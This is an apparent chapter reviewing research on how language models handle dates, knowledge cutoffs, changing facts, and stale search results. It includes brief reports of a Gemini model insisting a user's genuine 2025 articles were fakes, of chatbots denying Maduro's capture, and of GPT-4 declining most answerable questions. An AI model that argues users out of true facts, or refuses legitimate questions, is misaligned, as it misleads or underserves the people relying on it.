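*Carpe Diem* and *ViAdminShift* measure what models answer, while *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) examines how a year in the question leads to the answer. The researchers used prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the answer is Real Madrid but becomes Juventus if the year is changed to 2020. They tested four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and kept only questions that the models answered correctly for at least two different years in which the correct answers differed.

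They found that the year affects the answer by two routes. First, it changes how the model represents the person. The researchers ran the prompt once with each year and copied the activations at the last token of "Cristiano Ronaldo" from the 2020 run into the 2010 run. This made Juventus more likely and Real Madrid less likely, and barely affected the other clubs. A general "2020" signal, estimated from prompts about other people, reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect, so the year mostly changes what the model retrieves about Ronaldo in particular.

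In the second route, the last position in the prompt, from which the model predicts the answer, takes in the year directly, and later layers turn this into a preference for one club. To measure this route, Niwa and colleagues used the difference *d* between the logits (raw scores) of Juventus and Real Madrid. They transferred only the direct signal from the 2020 run and computed

*R* = (*d*(after) − *d*(2010)) / (*d*(2020) − *d*(2010))

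An *R* of 0 means that the transfer changed nothing, and an *R* of 1 that it fully restored the 2020 result. The four models' average *R* ranged from about 0.37 to 0.49, so this route accounts for much, but not all, of the effect. On 73% to 82% of the questions where at least one route helped, both did. The first route mattered more for questions about who held a post, and the second for questions about sports teams.

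These results help explain how adding a date to a question can bring out a fact that the question alone doesn't. They don't show that adding a date makes models more accurate, because the researchers excluded the questions that models got wrong. All the years also fall between 2010 and 2020, well before the models' cutoffs.

The study also doesn't explain why a date works less well in the system prompt. The system prompt comes before the person's name too, so both routes should be available. One possible reason is that training text contains many sentences that begin with a year and then name a person, but far fewer where the answer depends on a date hundreds of words earlier. Researchers could test this by tracing a date from the system prompt in the same way.

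### Telling a model that it is earlier

If a stated date controlled which facts a model used, a model told that it is 2012 should also leave out what happened in 2013. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ExAnte* with four tasks and three models from 2024. In one task, they named a date shortly before a disaster, election result or other surprise and asked the model when the event happened. They used only events whose dates the model could recall, and counted the correct date as a leak. The table shows how often the models leaked when the prompt gave only a date, and when it also told them not to use later information.

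| Model | Date only, a week before | Date only, a year before | With instruction, a week before | With instruction, a year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.3% | 12.1% | 38.0% | 3.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.3% | 27.9% | 26.7% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97.4% | 86.1% | 97.7% | 71.7% |

The wording of the questions encourages some of these leaks. "What was the exact date" of an event implies that the event has already happened, so the model has to follow either the wording or the date it was given. One published example sets "today" to January 28, 2012 and asks when the cruise ship Costa Concordia ran aground. That happened on January 13, so a correct answer uses no later information.

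The stock-price task avoids this problem by asking for a price one year after the stated date. Liu and colleagues counted a leak when the prediction came within 3% of the real price. With only a date, GPT-4o leaked in 86.6% of cases, and adding the instruction reduced this to 7.2%. But the average distance between its predictions and human analysts' forecasts rose from 72 to 491, so it stopped leaking partly by giving implausible prices. The instruction didn't help when the task was to list notable research papers from before a date. GPT-4o's leak rate was 82% without it and 86% with it.

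Newer versions of these models exist, but the difference between the two kinds of prompt is still useful. Giving the date often had little effect unless the prompt also told the model what to do with it, and even then the result depended on the task. A developer who wants warnings about outdated facts should therefore ask for them explicitly, because a model given only the date has to infer that a warning is needed.

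### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

In November 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote on X about trying Google's Gemini 3 before its release. When he told the model that it was 2025, he wrote, it "kept inventing reasons why I must be trying to trick it". He showed it articles and images from that year, but it called them fakes and pointed out supposed signs that AI had generated them. He later realised that he had not switched on the search tool. Once he did, the model looked up the date and agreed that it was 2025.

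Karpathy suspected that he had been given an early version with an outdated system prompt. If so, the model may have had two dates, an old one from the developer and the true one from the user, and followed the developer's. His post can't settle this, and it describes one conversation with a version that most people never used. It does show that a user's word may not be enough to correct a model's date, and that the result can be worse than a missing warning. A stale answer leaves the reader uninformed, but a model that argues against real evidence can talk the reader out of something true. (Some products that do search have also denied real news events.)

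Van Adrichem and colleagues cite this post and a September 2025 post by the programmer Simon Willison as examples of the harm that can result when a model is wrong about the current date. Willison asked Nano Banana, Google's image model, for key events of December 2024. It replied that the date was in the future, although Google documented a cutoff of June 2025. So a model can also assume the current date is earlier than the end of its training text.

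### What developers tell their models

Many products add the date without showing it to the user. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 could state the day's date even with an empty system prompt, because OpenAI's servers insert it. The standard prompt formats of Llama 3.1 and gpt-oss also insert the date.

Telling a model the date can also slightly change its scores on questions whose answers don't depend on time. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave nine models such questions and changed only the date, using every day of 2024. The gap between a model's best and worst day averaged 2.5 percentage points on multiple-choice tests and 7.8 on maths problems, with a maximum of 14.4. No date was consistently better than another. Comparing the best and worst of 366 days exaggerates what a typical user would notice. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a broad exam-style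 test, the standard deviation across dates was less than 1% of the average score, about the same as from rewording the system prompt. But a study that tests one date and finds a gain of two or three points may be measuring this noise. The noise is far too small to explain the changes that Phan and Nguyen found.

Anthropic's system prompt for Claude Opus 4.1, published in August 2025, gave the current date, a reliable knowledge cutoff of the end of January 2025, and instructions for handling the gap between them. Anthropic told Claude to answer as a well-informed person from January 2025 would if they were talking to someone from the present. If a user asked about something like who currently holds an elected office, Claude was to give its latest information and say that things may have changed since the cutoff. It was also told to neither agree with nor deny claims about later events.

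A model that followed the instruction about officials would give the warning that is missing when a model just names Tom Wolf. Following the instruction about later events would prevent the kind of argument that Karpathy had with Gemini. Anthropic rewrites these prompts as it releases new models, so the current wording may differ.

OpenAI sets out how it wants its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec. The first version, from May 2024, told models to express uncertainty about questions beyond their knowledge, and it ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst:

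1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

This order is sensible for a single reply, but it doesn't show when a model should warn that a fact might have changed. A warning makes the outcome slightly worse if the fact is still true and better if it isn't. Whether to warn depends on the size of each effect, which the ranking doesn't include.

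Suppose a model loses 1 point for an unnecessary warning and saves 9 by warning about a stale answer. If the chance that the answer is stale is *p*, warning is worthwhile when 9*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means *p* is above 10%. In a subject where 20% of facts change each year, *p* passes 10% about six months after the effective cutoff. To apply such a rule, a model would need to know the date, its own cutoff and how quickly the subject changes.

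This version of the Model Spec recommended hedges such as "I think" and "I believe". These express doubt, but they don't indicate that the answer may be out of date or what the reader should check. OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec several times.

These documents state what developers want, but not how often the models comply. A direct test would give one model the same date and time-sensitive questions, with and without the instruction to mention possible changes, and count the warnings in each set of replies. None of the studies above did this. The results from Vietnam give some reason to doubt that the instruction works, because a date in the system prompt often had little effect there. But those prompts supplied only a date, and an explicit request for a warning may work better.

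Even if Anthropic's instruction works, companies that build on the API have to write their own.

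## Can a model tell which questions have changing answers?

Language models can often tell whether a question's answer changes over time, but they are much worse at judging how soon it will change. This matters because a fact that lasts thirty years on average is probably still true eighteen months after the effective cutoff, while one that lasts a year probably isn't. A simple formula can use the average duration and the time since the cutoff to give a rough estimate of how likely a fact is to have changed, but it fails badly for positions with fixed terms.

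### Questions that don't mention time

Some questions contain a word such as "latest" or "now" that suggests the answer may change, but many don't. "Who owns Dynabook?" has the same grammatical form as "Who wrote *1984*?", but only the first answer can change. To tell the two apart, a model has to know that a company's owner can change and a finished novel's author can't.

*Shared Doubt* (2026), a study of models' confidence in several languages, used a model to remove time-sensitive questions from its test. The prompt included three examples of questions to remove. The first asks for the latest version of Android, and the second asks who the chief executive of Apple is. Only the first has a word, "latest", that signals a changing answer. The third asks how old the president of France is, which changes on every birthday and can change again after an election. The prompt also included examples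 of questions to keep, such as when the character Prentiss comes back to the television series *Criminal Minds*. Even this hand-picked example is doubtful, because she left and returned more than once.

A question without a time marker can also leave unclear which answer the person wants. *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026) asked small models who won the MTV Europe Music Award for Best Video, first with no mention of time, then with "recently", and then with a year. Scores dipped for 2023 and 2024 in all three versions, most likely because of the models' training cutoffs, so a time marker doesn't make up for missing knowledge.

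The answers to some questions change faster at some times than at others. For example, the leader of the Olympic medal table can change several times a day during the Games and then stays the same until the next Games. To judge how soon this answer will go out of date, a model needs to know whether the Games are on.

Search engines had this problem long before chatbots, because they have to decide when a new page should rank above an older, more popular one. Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026), in *How often do Answers Change?*, trace research on the problem back to at least 2003. They also describe Temporalia, a series of research competitions that began in 2014, in which entrants sorted search queries into those about the past, recent events, the future, or no particular time.

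### Sorting questions into changing and fixed

*Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) introduced EverGreenQA, the largest test of whether modern chatbots can tell which questions have changing answers. The test has 4,757 questions. Most came from people using an AI chat assistant, and GPT-4.1 generated another 1,449. Linguists labelled each question "evergreen" if its answer stays the same and "mutable" if it changes. GPT-4.1 then translated the questions from Russian into English, and from English into French, German, Hebrew, Arabic and Chinese.

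The researchers trained a small classifier, EG-E5, on 3,487 of the questions and used the other 1,270 to compare it with twelve language models. Each language model saw ten labelled examples before classifying each question. The researchers scored every system by weighted F1. For each class, F1 combines the share of questions the system put in that class that belong there with the share of the class's questions that it found. Weighted F1 averages the scores for the two classes in proportion to their size. A perfect score is 1.

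| System | Weighted F1, average over seven languages |
|---|---|
| EG-E5 (trained classifier) | 0.906 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.875 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.874 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.838 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.807 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.791 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.674 |
| Random baseline | 0.637 |
| Phi-3 medium, 4k version | 0.503 |

The random baseline's score of 0.637 is well above 0.5, which suggests that one class is much larger than the other. A baseline that guessed each class as often as it occurs would get that score if about 76% of the questions belonged to one class. GPT-4.1's 0.807 is only about halfway between the random baseline and a perfect score. Model size doesn't explain the ranking, since Qwen's 32-billion-parameter model beat its 72-billion-parameter one. Newer models have replaced all of these and may well score higher.

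EG-E5 outscored the language models partly because it could learn the linguists' labeling convention from thousands of examples. The linguists usually treated a fact as fixed if it had stayed the same for 20 to 30 years. The language models' instructions described a fixed answer as one that "almost never changes" and a changing one as lasting several years or less, which leaves no obvious class for a fact that changes every fifteen years. EG-E5 averaged 0.848 on FreshQA, whose questions came from other researchers, but Pletenev and colleagues had used that test to choose among candidate classifiers. They don't report the language models' scores on FreshQA, so EG-E5 might not lead there.

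The classifier's mistakes show how much background knowledge the task requires. It treated the most popular social network and the number of works Stephen King has written as fixed, and the area of Liechtenstein and the length of the shortest war in history as changing. The answer to a question about an actor's films is fixed only if the actor is dead, and the classifier often can't tell. It also labeled questions about the best actor of 2024 as changing, apparently because it couldn't know that 2024 was over.

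Some of the labels are debatable too. The linguists marked "Who is Messi?" as evergreen, although a good answer would probably name his current club. They gave the same label to a question about how many elephant species currently exist, but the classifier flagged it as changing. The classifier's answer is defensible, since the International Union for Conservation of Nature began assessing African forest and savanna elephants as separate species in 2021.

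EG-E5 wrongly flagged fixed answers as changing about twice as often as it missed changing ones. This imbalance is probably better for a product that adds warnings, since an unnecessary warning does less harm than a missing one.

### Uncertainty and GPT-4o's searches

A model's uncertainty score might reveal that a question's answer changes, even if nobody asks the model to classify the question. Pletenev and colleagues tested this with eleven open models on 200 evergreen and 200 mutable questions. The correlations between the uncertainty scores and the labels ranged from 0.17 to 0.35, so the scores account for about 3% to 12% of the variation in the labels. Asking a model directly whether the answer changes works much better.

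The researchers see a weak trend towards higher correlations in larger models, but their figures hardly support it. The correlation with perplexity was 0.33 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.20 for Llama 3.1 70B. In their appendix, they report no clear relationship with model size.

They also put the same 400 questions to GPT-4o on ChatGPT's website and recorded when it searched the web. The linguists' labels and EG-E5's predictions each had a correlation of at least 0.66 with its searches, compared with 0.36 for the best uncertainty score. If GPT-4o searched for half of the questions, a correlation of 0.66 with the labels would mean that its decision whether to search matched them about 83% of the time. That is a fairly strong match, but for about one question in six, GPT-4o would still have searched when the answer was fixed or relied on memory when it was changing.

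Pletenev and colleagues conclude that whether a question's answer changes is a better predictor of GPT-4o's searches than uncertainty is. But the uncertainty scores apparently came from the eleven open models, since ChatGPT's website doesn't show GPT-4o's probabilities. GPT-4o's own uncertainty may have influenced its searches more than these scores suggest.

A model can correctly answer a question whose answer changes, so a changeability score is limited as a predictor of errors. The researchers used EG-E5's output to predict whether Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly on six older tests. On its own, the output had an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.52, which is no better than guessing. Adding it to the uncertainty scores changed the best AUROC on each test by between −0.02 and +0.03. The gains by this measure are small, although the paper emphasises that scores using changeability came first in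 16 of 18 comparisons. One reason for the small gains is that at most 18% of the questions in these tests had changing answers, so most of the model's errors had other causes.

### Does a model represent changeability internally?

*MuLan* gives the best evidence that models store something about which facts change. It covers 35 kinds of facts from Wikidata. Thirteen change over time, such as which club a footballer plays for. Twelve have one fixed answer, such as where someone was born, and ten have several fixed answers, such as which countries border France. The last group serves as a control. Training text mentions several clubs for Gianluigi Buffon and several neighbours for France, so without this group a probe could succeed just by detecting that a question has more than one answer.

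The researchers trained linear probes on the activations of six models with about 7 billion parameters. They tested each probe on kinds of facts absent from its training data, so it could not succeed by memorising that heads of government change. The probes separated changeable facts from fixed ones with 74% to 89% accuracy. A classifier given only the words of the sentence templates reached 60% to 64%, and how often people write about a subject didn't explain the probes' accuracy either.

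This suggests that a model's activations carry general information about whether an answer changes. The evidence is limited, though, because the dataset's 47,000 questions cover only 35 kinds of facts. The researchers had to divide these among training, validation and testing, so each probe was tested on only a handful of new kinds.

*Temporal Conflicts in LLMs* (Dey, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) repeated parts of the study, but not the probes. It confirmed that models, including the newer Gemma 3 models, are less accurate and less confident on *MuLan*'s changeable facts. Gemma 3 12B gave the first token of its answer an average probability of 0.87 when the fact had a single fixed answer and 0.77 when it was changeable.

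The pattern didn't hold in *DYNAMICQA*, where four models were slightly more confident about changing facts than static ones. Dey and colleagues point out that 1,369 of the study's 2,495 changing facts had an edit count of just two, and that some of the facts, such as who directed a film, can't really change. A test with labels like these can't show much about whether models can tell which facts change.

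Dey and colleagues also corrected an error in *DYNAMICQA*'s code, which had compared some answers with the wrong reference. With the code fixed, the models answered 12% to 23% of the questions correctly without help, rather than the 7% to 13% measured before. *DYNAMICQA*'s finding that models are less likely to adopt a passage's answer when a fact changes over time also depends on the dataset. The pattern reversed on *MuLan*'s facts, where Llama 2 adopted the passage's answer for 80% of the changeable facts and 70% of those with a single fixed answer.

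### How soon will the answer change?

Sorting answers into changing and fixed puts an exchange rate in the same class as the owner of a computer company, although the exchange rate changes much more often. In RecencyQA, a test by Piryani and colleagues with 4,031 questions, the model estimates how long it will be until each answer changes. The twelve classes are within an hour, a few hours, a day, a few days, a week, a few weeks, a month, a few months, a year or a few years, after many years, and never.

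The researchers took some questions from FreshQA and two other tests and had Llama 3.3 70B write the rest. The same model also produced the labels. It classified every question 13 times, and the most common class became the label. (Piryani and colleagues say that 13 replies always produce a majority among twelve classes. In fact they guarantee only that some class gets at least two votes, and two classes can tie.)

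Six graduate students then checked a sample of 240 questions, with three students judging each one. Their majority choice matched the model's label for 76% of the questions and was within one class of it for 81%. The students also saw a short invented context meant to lead to that label, so they might have agreed with it less often if they had seen only the question. A model that always answered as these students did would have scored 76% on the sample, so 76% is a fairer benchmark than 100%.

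Piryani and colleagues tested six open models with several kinds of prompt. When the models saw only the question, Gemma 3 27B was the most accurate, at 52% with a few examples in its prompt. Random guessing among the twelve classes would be right about 8% of the time. Gemma's answers were within one class of the label 79% of the time, so most of its errors were small. Qwen2.5 72B, told to reason step by step, was within one class 81% of the time but exactly right only 43% of the time.

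The effect of a small error in estimating how soon an answer will change depends on how much time has passed since the model's effective cutoff. After eighteen months, confusing "within a week" with "within a few weeks" makes no difference, because the answer has almost certainly changed either way. Confusing "within a few years" with "after many years" does matter, because it can determine whether a warning is worthwhile.

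Gemma did much worse when the right class depended on circumstances. For each such question, the researchers wrote two contexts that called for different classes. For a question about the Olympic medal table, for example, one context could give a date during the Games and the other a date between Games. Gemma chose the right class for 47% of the first contexts and 45% of the second, but got both right for only 14.8% of the questions. If its results in the two contexts had been independent, it would have got both right about 21% of the time. The lower figure suggests that it often gave the same class in both contexts, as if the new information had made no difference.

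The 14.8% may be somewhat too pessimistic. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 voted on whether the speed at which each question's answer changes depends on context, but the researchers overrode a vote of "no" if Llama's 13 replies varied. Some of the 1,121 questions labelled context-dependent may therefore only reflect Llama's uncertainty. All six tested models are also open, and the strongest current systems would probably do better.

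### Predicting how long a fact lasts

A system can predict how long a particular answer will stay true instead of choosing a class for the question. In *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, Zhang and Choi (2023) built such systems from BERT, a small language model from 2018. They turned each fact into a statement, added the word "lasting" and two blanks, and trained BERT to predict the duration from its representation of the blanks. The training examples included thousands of Wikidata facts whose start and end dates show how long they lasted.

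On facts from real Google searches, the prediction was within three years of the true duration 65% of the time. Always predicting the average duration came that close only 11% of the time. That baseline is easy to beat because a few very long-lasting facts push the average up. Most of the answers change every one to ten years, so always guessing four years would probably come within three years far more often than 11% of the time. The best system's average error was still 8.15 years, compared with 10.61 for the baseline.

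Zhang and Choi then multiplied a question-answering model's confidence in an answer by the predicted chance that the fact lasts at least as long as the time gap. If a model is 90% confident in an answer and the fact has a 40% chance of lasting three years, the model's adjusted confidence after three years is 0.9 × 0.4, or 36%.

The test used 322 questions and models trained on answers from 2018. The models were graded against answers from 2021, and nearly half had changed by then. The main measure was calibration error, the average difference between a model's confidence and its accuracy. For a T5 model answering from memory, the adjustment lowered this error from 0.265 to 0.131. That looks like an excellent result, since perfect knowledge of which answers had changed would have lowered it to 0.116.

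But simply lowering the confidence of every answer by the same amount brought the error down to 0.180. The adjustment also left the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones almost unchanged, going from 0.766 to 0.765. For a second system, which read an old copy of Wikipedia, the AUROC rose from 0.629 to 0.654. The method made T5's confidence more realistic on average but hardly helped a reader pick out the wrong answers.

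Duration predictions were more useful for choosing when to look something up. Zhang and Choi let T5 answer from memory if the predicted chance of a change was below 50%, and otherwise used a second system that consulted the 2021 version of Wikipedia. Together, the two systems answered 20.5% of the questions correctly and consulted Wikipedia for 46% of them. Using the second system for every question gave 19.6% correct answers.

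On the same 322 questions, GPT-4 declined to answer 95% of those whose answers had changed between 2018 and 2021 and 79% of those whose answers had not. Zhang and Choi conclude that it abstained too often. That seems a little harsh, since all the questions were the kind whose answers can change, and some answers that were stable through 2021 may have changed later. But a reader who sees the model refuse most questions learns very little about which facts are likely to be out of date.

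### Estimating the chance that a fact has changed

A rough estimate requires only two numbers, the average duration of that kind of fact and the time gap. Suppose a fact is equally likely to change in any short period, regardless of how long it has already lasted. If the mean duration is *D* years, the chance of a change in a short period of *h* years is about *h*/*D*. The chance that the fact survives *t* years is then (1 − *h*/*D*) multiplied by itself *t*/*h* times, which approaches exp(−*t*/*D*) as *h* gets smaller. This gives

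P(changed) = 1 − exp(−time gap / mean duration)

For a post with a mean tenure of 4 years and a time gap of 1.5 years, the result is 1 − exp(−0.375), or about 31%. The table gives the estimate for other cases.

| Mean duration | After 6 months | After 18 months | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 39% | 78% | 95% |
| 4 years | 12% | 31% | 53% |
| 10 years | 5% | 14% | 26% |
| 30 years | 2% | 5% | 10% |

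*HALO* (2025) applies a similar idea to databases of dated facts. It calculates each fact's half-life from the average time between past updates and uses it to filter out facts that are probably old. Under the formula above, the half-life is 0.69 times the mean duration, or about 2.8 years for a post held for four years on average. With a constant rate of change, the expected remaining life is the same at any starting point, as *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explains in a different setting, so the estimate doesn't require knowing when the current holder took office.

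The formula ignores how long someone has already been in office, so it works poorly when terms are fixed. Tom Wolf had governed Pennsylvania for nearly eight years when Llama 2's pretraining text ended in September 2022. With a mean tenure of eight years, the formula gives a 17% chance that the state has a different governor 18 months later. The real chance was close to 100%, because he had reached his term limit and was due to leave within four months. For a model whose knowledge ends just after an inauguration, the formula overestimates the chance of a change, since the new governor will almost certainly still be in office 18 months later.

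Averaged over many cases, the error is much smaller. If a post changes hands exactly every four years and a model's knowledge ends at a random point in the term, the chance of a change within 18 months is 1.5/4, or 37.5%. The formula gives 31%. The estimate is reasonable for a large group of posts but can be almost worthless for one governor. A model can do better by using election dates and term limits.

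Unscheduled changes don't follow a constant rate either. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) measured how long Wikipedia text lasts before it is replaced and fitted curves of the form exp(−(*t*/*τ*)^*κ*), where *τ* sets the timescale. This is the constant-rate formula when *κ* is 1, but when *κ* is below 1, text becomes less likely to be replaced the longer it has lasted. In all six groups of text where replacements occurred, *κ* was between 0.17 and 0.35. For the main content of articles, the fitted curve gives a 31% chance of replacement within 30 days and 57% within a year. A constant rate that gave 31% in 30 days would reach 99% in a year. A log-normal curve fitted even better. Many Wikipedia edits are probably corrections or changes of wording, so the pattern may be less extreme for facts about the world.

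Mixing different kinds of facts can produce this effect even if each fact changes at a constant rate. Suppose half the posts in a group change hands every year on average and half every ten years. At first, a randomly chosen post has about a 36% chance of changing hands within a year. After two years, about 86% of the posts that have not changed hands belong to the slower half, and the chance that one of these remaining posts changes hands in the next year is about 17%. Using a separate mean for each kind of post, such as football coach or central bank governor, removes much of this error.

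An average of how often an answer changes can also go out of date. Zhang and Choi give the example of the world's tallest building, a record that changes more often as technology advances. During the Olympics, an average taken over several years would badly underestimate how quickly the medal table changes.

The estimated chance that an answer has changed also depends on the date the model counts from. Llama 2 named Thomas Tuchel as the coach of Paris Saint-Germain, although he had left in December 2020. If coaches last two years on average and someone asks in September 2023, counting from the model's stated cutoff a year earlier gives a 39% chance that the answer has changed. Counting from Tuchel's departure, the latest date at which the answer was right, gives 75%. A model that counts from its stated cutoff will therefore underestimate the chance of change for every subject where its knowledge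 stops earlier.

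## Why do models with web search still give old answers?

On January 3, 2026, the United States raided Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, when news organisations had already reported the capture, the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT, which could search the web, replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, answered that Maduro was still president as of late 2025 and that any sensational claims probably came from misinformation. *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, quotes both replies.

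Search prevents a stale answer only if the product runs a search, the query suits the question, and the results include a current page. The model then has to use that page instead of an older one or its own stored knowledge. There is good evidence that old pages mislead models. Outsiders know much less about how often products fail to search, because companies don't publish what triggers a search.

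### Three readings of the Maduro answers

Wired called the replies "expected behavior", since a model can't learn about events after its training cutoff. According to CJR, the version of ChatGPT that Wired used had a cutoff of September 2024. The cutoff explains why the model's stored knowledge still had Maduro in office, but not why a product with a search tool relied on that knowledge.

The Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question on January 5, and this time it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so CJR attributes the difference to ChatGPT being inconsistent about when it searches. CJR calls the failure a product defect, because OpenAI and Perplexity both advertise search as the feature that keeps their answers current.

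In *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that a "pure" language model is inherently stuck at the time of its training and has no stable picture of the world that it can revise. But he also reports that Claude and Google's chatbot did not get the question wrong. Those products run on language models with the same limit, so the limit alone can't explain why ChatGPT and Perplexity failed.

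Marcus also suspects that companies employ large numbers of people to patch such errors one at a time. His evidence is that ChatGPT had apparently stopped making this mistake when he tried it a couple of hours later. Levante-EMV's *La IA falla con Venezuela* (2026), a report in a Spanish regional newspaper, says that ChatGPT kept denying the raid for most of the day and acknowledged it about 24 hours later. If OpenAI had patched the answer for everyone within hours, the later denials should not have happened. Both reports could be correct if ChatGPT searched the web in some conversations but not others, or if a patch reached users gradually.

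The Tow Center's explanation fits the facts best, but its own test is weak evidence. It asked the question only once, on January 5, when a search engine could find far more articles about the raid than on January 3. So we can't tell from the correct answer it got whether ChatGPT had skipped the search on January 3 or had run one and got nothing useful from it.

The evidence about Perplexity is more direct. A company spokesperson told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". According to CJR, the system therefore used less computing power on it, which could produce an answer based on old data. This is a fault in how the product handled the question, so the company can fix it without a new kind of model.

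Wired calls this expected, and it is right that a model answering from memory will be out of date. But readers still have to guess when the product has answered from memory, and the wording of the replies made that harder. Perplexity's reply included a date, "as of late 2025", which could have served as a warning, but the rest of the reply described the news as false.

### When the product doesn't search

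A live search costs money and makes the user wait, so most products don't run one for every question. According to CJR, an automated system uses the question and its context to decide whether to search. Such a system can rely on stored knowledge when a search is needed. In EverGreenQA, for instance, linguists labeled which questions have answers that change, and GPT-4o's searches only partly matched those labels.

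*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* suggests how much accuracy chatbots lose when they don't search. Over two weeks in February 2026, its researchers gave six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions, in six languages, about stories the BBC had published the same day. The prompts included the date. In a comparison with search switched on and off, accuracy was 89% to 97% with search and 51% to 61% without it. Each question had five options, so blind guessing would score 20%.

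Those questions asked about details of new events, for which a model has no old answer. A model that does have an old answer may be even less likely to search, because nothing seems to be missing. Tom's Guide's *Think your AI chatbot is up to date?*, from September 2026, compared ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on five questions, and two of Claude's answers fit this idea. Claude, which the article identifies as version 4.6, correctly answered that Spain had won the 2026 World Cup. But when asked for the newest iPhone, it named the iPhone 17 series, although Apple had already announced the iPhone 18 Pro.

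The World Cup took place months after Anthropic released Claude 4.6, so the model must have got the winner from a search or some other fresh text. It could have known about the iPhone 17 from its training. But the article doesn't record when Claude searched, and an old web page could have produced the same answer.

Another of Claude 4.6's answers was wrong for a different reason. It named Opus 5 as Anthropic's newest public flagship, even though the same reply mentioned Fable 5.1, the newer model that the writer counted as correct. Claude 4.6 can't have learned of Fable 5.1 in training, so it evidently had newer information and drew the wrong conclusion from it. These examples come from five questions, each asked once, so they don't show how common such failures are.

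### What the search brings back

Among the best chatbots in the *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* test, Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% of the questions correctly with search on, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4% and GPT-5 85.0%. On a later day's questions, average accuracy fell from 87% when the chatbots were given answer options to about 70% when they were not.

The researchers had three language models sort the 1,497 wrong answers by cause.

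| Cause of the error | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| The search found no relevant or sufficient page | 38.8% |
| The search found a page on the same topic with different details | 32.7% |
| The reply was in an unusable format | 9.2% |
| The model overrode the evidence with its own reasoning or beliefs | 8.2% |
| The model tied a fact to the wrong person, organisation or place | 4.5% |
| The model misread the right page | 3.3% |
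| The model confused dates or gave outdated information | 1.8% |
| The model dropped a qualifier, such as "proposed" | 1.5% |

Only 27 errors out of 12,600 answers fell into the row for outdated information. This is weak evidence that search has almost eliminated stale answers, because most of the questions concerned details that had never had an earlier answer, such as the time of a car crash in Kanpur. The rows also overlap. If a search finds nothing and the model falls back on an old fact, the error could belong in the first row or the second to last. The three models that sorted the errors all agreed on only 54.5% of the cases.

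The table also can't show how often a poor query caused the error, because a bad query and a bad search engine both lead to a missing page. The study's Hindi results show how hard it is to separate the two. Accuracy was 79% in Hindi and 89% to 91% in the other five languages. One question asked what share of the world's merchant sailors come from India. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7%, but models answered from English-language sources, which gave 10% to 12%. Either an English query or a search engine that ranks English pages higher could have caused this.

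A model can also put an outdated fact into its search query. If someone asks about the Pennsylvania governor's budget, the model might search for "Governor Tom Wolf budget" because Wolf was governor in its training data. The engine will return pages from Wolf's time in office, which will seem to confirm that he is still governor. Searching for "Pennsylvania governor budget 2026" avoids the problem.

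### An old page beside a new one

Even a good query returns old pages, because they stay online. To measure how much this matters, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *HoH*, compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024 and used a program and language models to find sentences in which a fact had changed. From each change they generated a question with a current answer, an outdated answer and the sentence supporting each answer. This produced 96,124 questions and a collection of 219,463 documents that contains both the new and the old versions of articles.

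They then built a search engine over this collection. When it ranked documents only by how well their words matched the question, the top five results included a current document for 87% of the questions and an outdated one for 88%. Old and new versions use nearly the same words, so they matched the questions about equally well.

Ranking older documents lower reduced the share of questions with an outdated document in the top five to 50%, but it also reduced the share with a current one, to 70%. An article that nobody has edited for years may still be right, and this method pushes it down the list too.

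Next, Ouyang and colleagues tested how models handle a mixture of pages. They gave the model the current date and each document's last-modified date, and told it to prioritize the newest information. The table compares two sets of three passages. Both include the current passage, but in one set an outdated passage replaces an irrelevant one. The replies not counted in the table expressed uncertainty.

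| Model | Current and two irrelevant passages: right / wrong | Current, outdated and one irrelevant passage: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0% / 4.3% | 81.1% / 14.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4% / 4.9% | 66.9% / 18.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.2% / 4.1% | 54.5% / 19.9% |

One outdated passage more than tripled the rate of wrong answers in every model, even though the right answer was also in the input. The two smaller models also expressed uncertainty more often, so caution accounted for part of their drop in accuracy.

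The order of the passages also mattered. When the prompt contained only the current and the outdated passage, Llama 3.1 70B answered 90% of the questions correctly with the current one first and 75% with it last. Qwen2.5 7B did better with the current passage last, answering 70% correctly, compared with 42% when it came first. Developers therefore can't solve the problem by always putting the newest page first.

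The worst results came when the search returned an outdated passage and no current one. Ouyang and colleagues found that models then gave confident wrong answers, but tended to admit that they didn't know when the search returned no useful passage.

These numbers probably don't carry over directly to commercial products. The models date from 2024, and the collection deliberately contains an old version of every article. The researchers acknowledge that the outdated documents were earlier versions of the same pages, while old information on the web comes from many different sources. An old news story that looks nothing like the current one might be easier to recognise as old.

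### When an old page replaces a right answer

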